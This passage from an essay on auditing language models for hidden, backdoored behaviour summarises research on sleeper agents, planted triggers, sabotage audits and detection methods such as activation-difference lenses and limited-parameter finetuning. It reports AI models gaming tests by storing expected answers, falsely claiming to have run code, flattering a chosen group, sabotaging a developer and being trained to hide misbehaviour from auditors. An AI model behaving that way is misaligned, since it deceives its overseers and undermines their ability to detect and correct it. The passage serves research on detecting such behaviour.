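| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A helper that writes varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A helper that gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that gets the model to continue plain text | 58.0% |

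A model's training mattered about as much as the tools did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest kind, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Some tools produced the right evidence, but the agent failed to use it. For example, one model wrote programs that faked success on impossible coding problems by storing the expected answers. A tool that read its activations pointed to competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

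One of the 14 behaviours had a clear trigger condition. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An agent limited to chat rarely discovered this. When a tool had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A model with Christiano's switch couldn't write the factors of RSA-2048. But if something in its training had linked the switch to users who claim to have the factors, it might invent such a user, which would reveal the condition without anyone producing the trigger.

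The agent could then confirm its suspicion by claiming to work at Anthropic and reading the model's feedback. An auditor can't do this with the RSA trigger, so success rates like these probably overstate how well the same agent would do on it.

Anthropic has also tested the audit it uses before releasing its models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and cleared both harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. The result is encouraging for detecting open sabotage, but the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal anything.

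### From a condition to a prediction

Some methods get close to a trigger condition without producing a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tests its method on an open copy of a sleeper agent. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, though none of them triggered the model. For another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the results included roleplay as an archaic character. An overseer who has no hope of producing the trigger could use descriptions like these as pseudo-inputs. But both triggers resemble other phrases with similar meanings. A model that multiplies correctly rejects a nearly correct pair of factors like any other wrong pair, so looking for near misses wouldn't help with RSA-2048.

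A scanner from Microsoft is designed to recover the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour. It reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models trained to write insecure code. The scanner starts from training examples the model has memorised, so it could recover the experimenter's two primes if the model had memorised them, but not the factors of RSA-2048.

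Understanding correctly how a network detects its trigger may not be enough to predict what the network will do next. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence of words or word parts. Some internal features distinguished prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily cause the switch. Other features could make the model switch without the trigger. An overseer who activated only a detecting feature might see no change and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

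Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the suspected behaviour instead of the trigger. They train a model on blatant examples of the behaviour but let only a small, random share of the trainable weights change. Their hypothesis is that a model that already behaves this way in some hidden context will learn to do so everywhere more easily than one that doesn't. They measure

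recovered elicitability = behaviour score with few weights trainable / behaviour score with all of them trainable.

If a model scores 32 with 5% of the weights trainable and 80 with all of them, for example, the result is 0.4.

Kane and colleagues first tested five small models, each of which misbehaved in its own way when the system prompt stated that nobody would review its answers. Ten standard attacks without that trigger couldn't distinguish these models from harmless controls, but training 5% of the weights distinguished them for all five behaviours. They then dropped the controls and trained each of the five models on examples of every behaviour. Four of the models clearly learned their own hidden behaviour most readily.

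The method also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. Earlier researchers had searched a huge number of prompts and found some on which the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claimed to have run code that it hadn't. The same search found no prompts on which the model lashed out or recommended hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trainable, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

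Of the methods tested, this one comes closest to what an overseer needs for RSA-2048. The overseer could train Christiano's model and a comparable harmless model on examples of an attack, without knowing the factors, and see whether Christiano's model learned faster. Faster learning would suggest that it already attacks under some condition, but wouldn't show which one. Kane and colleagues didn't try a cryptographic trigger, and a crude branch that issues one harmful command might give the model little advantage in learning. The overseer also has to guess what kind of behaviour to look for. They must choose what share of the weights to train as well, since the model learns nothing if the share is too small and the difference between the models disappears if it is too large. Nobody has measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

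### The traces that narrow training leaves

Developers usually keep earlier versions of a model, so an auditor may be able to compare a suspect model with its predecessor. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this comparison could reveal what a model had learned between the two versions, even on unrelated text. They call their method the Activation Difference Lens.

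Suppose two activations are (0.2, 1.0) in the original model and (0.7, 1.0) in the fine-tuned one on a text about gardening. On a text about football, they are (0.9, −0.4) and (1.4, −0.4). The difference is (0.5, 0) both times, so fine-tuning made the same change on both topics. Minder and colleagues averaged such differences at each of the first five tokens across 10,000 ordinary texts. They translated the averages into words and used them to steer the fine-tuned model. A model trained on false facts about baking, when steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, wrote about a method for baking cakes.

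They applied the lens to 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning had taught the models false facts, harmful advice, a love of cats, or a game in which they hid a secret word. An agent based on GPT-5 received the results and could send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models, while an agent without the lens did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. A score of at least 4 out of 5 required specific details. The agent with the lens scored that high for 30% of the models, and the agent without it for 1%.

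Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by always representing baking a little. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that carries the trace with the same part of the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models they tried, while predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

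Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the signal. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the broad topic. In some models, the mixture also weakened the false belief that the researchers were trying to plant. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left little or no trace to begin with. The lens is therefore good at exposing a narrow change made late in training, but it might miss a condition that developed gradually during broad training. It also reveals the subject of the training without predicting what the model would do on a particular input.

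### Are planted conditions too easy?

These findings support the main objection to model organisms, that a planted condition may be easier to find than one that arises in training. An auditing tool may succeed because it detects traces of a short, narrow round of fine-tuning. Sheshadri and colleagues list this as a limitation of their 56 models. The CHIVE results also support this objection, since the kinds of tools that had helped auditors find planted flaws did not improve predictions about behaviour that nobody had planted.

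Hubinger accepts part of the objection. In the AXRP interview, he defends the sleeper agents as a test of safety training but is more cautious about what they show about tools that read a network's internals. Those tools depend on exactly how the network stores the behaviour, and the researchers had put it there artificially. He therefore calls the probes' success suggestive and wants to repeat the work on models that become deceptive with less intervention from researchers.

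Planted conditions could also be harder to find or remove than natural ones. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, suggested that artificial deception might sit in weights that are unusually hard for safety training to change, in which case real deception would be easier to remove. Hubinger thinks nobody can reliably predict which would be harder, but he told The Inside View that he guesses the sleeper agents understate the difficulty of removing real deception. An experimenter can also make a planted condition harder to find on purpose. Auditors were less successful when models had been trained not to confess, and the cryptographic results show that no efficient inspection can detect some planted backdoors.

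The usual reply to the objection is that a method that fails on planted conditions shouldn't be trusted on natural ones. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an overseer thinks a new method has a 30% chance of working on natural conditions. If it works on them, it has a 95% chance of passing a test on planted conditions, and if it doesn't, it still has a 60% chance of passing because the planted conditions are easier. Passing raises the overseer's estimate from 30% to about 40%, while failing lowers it to about 5%. Whenever planted conditions are much easier than natural ones, a failure is far more informative than a success.

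The reply is therefore a good reason to reject methods that fail on simple, undisguised triggers. It is less convincing when the experimenter has carefully hidden the trigger, since a method could fail that test and still work on an untampered model. Success on one set of models with planted triggers is a weak reason to trust a method, especially if the experimenter made them all in the same way. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because nobody knows which of these models best resembles a future dangerous one.

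Tests on natural behaviour, like those of Kane and colleagues, answer the objection more directly, but they are biased because somebody must first find the behaviour by other means. For example, a large search of prompts had already turned up Qwen's false claims about running code. These tests can't include a natural condition that no search can trigger, the kind that worries Christiano and Hubinger, until its trigger becomes available.
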